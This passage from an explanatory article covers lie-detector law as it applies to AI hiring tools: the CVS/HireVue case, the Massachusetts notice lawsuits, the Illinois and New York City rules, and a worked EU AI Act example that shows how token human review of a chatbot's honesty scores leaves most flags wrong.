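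The judge did not decide whether the HireVue interview was a lie detector test, because CVS had not challenged that part of the complaint at this stage. The case settled in July 2024, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), and JD Supra's *Compliance Check* describes the settlement as confidential. The settlement did not resolve whether software that scores integrity is legal, a wider question that Bloomberg Law's *New Lie-Detecting AI for Job Interviews Risks Violating Old Laws* (2024) saw the case as raising.

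### More lawsuits, mostly about a missing sentence

Baker's lawyers filed two more class actions against retailers within two months of the settlement. By May 2025, Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) described a growing number of cases over the missing notice.

These cases are much easier to prove than a claim about software, because the plaintiff only has to show the application form. Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Employers Required to Provide Job Applicants Notice* puts the minimum damages at $500 per violation, so a class of 10,000 applicants could claim $5 million. But an employer can fix the problem by adding two sentences to its form, without testing or removing an honesty score. Judge Saris noted that applicants who never took a HireVue interview might have more trouble showing harm in federal court. Jones Day reports that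 the two later suits were in state court.

Illinois and New York City regulate the use of AI in hiring but do not deal directly with lie detection. Illinois requires employers to explain AI analysis of video interviews to applicants and get their consent. Since January 2026, it has also required employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring more generally, including to assess typed answers. New York City requires a yearly bias audit for certain hiring tools, which compares results by sex, race and ethnicity but does not test whether an honesty score is accurate.

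A human's role in the decision can also take a tool outside New York City's rule. The rule covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A manager who gave an honesty score the same weight as a résumé could therefore avoid the audit, even if the score caused many of the rejections.

### One chatbot at a border and in a hiring office

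A hypothetical chatbot asks typed questions and calculates an honesty score from the words alone. Like the software in the earlier example, it flags 80 liars and 1,980 honest people among 10,000 interviewees.

Suppose an EU country's border agency starts using a lie-detecting interviewer on visa applicants. Because the software rates their accounts, it is high-risk under point 7(c) of Annex III to the EU AI Act, and perhaps also under 7(a). From December 2027, the provider has to meet the Act's design and accuracy requirements, and the agency has to assign trained overseers, tell applicants about the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assess its effect on fundamental rights. The agency already has to respect the GDPR's limits on automated decisions.

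Suppose the agency gives officers a course on automation bias, an override button and full authority to use it. They open every flagged file, see the score first, and have only the chatbot transcript to judge by. If they reject 3.2% of the flags, the rate at which Catalan prison officials disagreed with RisCanvi, and do so equally for liars and honest people, then

flags rejected = 0.032 × 2,060 ≈ 66

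honest people still flagged = 1,980 − 0.032 × 1,980 ≈ 1,917

The agency could point to the 66 overrides as proof that its officers exercised judgment. It could plausibly argue that it met the wording of Article 14, yet only about 4% of the remaining flags would be correct, the same as before the review. An applicant would have a better argument under Article 26 that officers without records lacked the necessary support, or under the GDPR that their review was a token gesture.

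A private employer then buys the same chatbot and rejects everyone it flags. In the EU, this use is high-risk under 4(a), so the employer will also need competent overseers and must inform applicants. It generally won't have to carry out the fundamental rights assessment, which applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services. If no human considers the rejections, the employer is probably already breaking the GDPR unless an exception applies. Having a manager approve the whole list of 2,060 names at once probably doesn't count as the meaningful involvement that regulators expect.

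The same two uses would have different results in the United States:

| User | Position under lie detector law | Would a human reviewer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private employer in Massachusetts | Probably illegal, because the chatbot purports to detect deception | No |
| Private employer in a state without such a law | Unclear under the federal definition | No, the definition covers results that a person uses |
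| US border agency questioning travelers | The federal employment law does not apply | No |
| US border agency hiring officers | Exempt from the federal law | No |

The Massachusetts employer would have to remove the honesty score, even if its managers reviewed each score carefully. It could keep using the chatbot to ask questions and record answers, with the required notice on the application form. A recruiter could check the applicant's claims with former employers.
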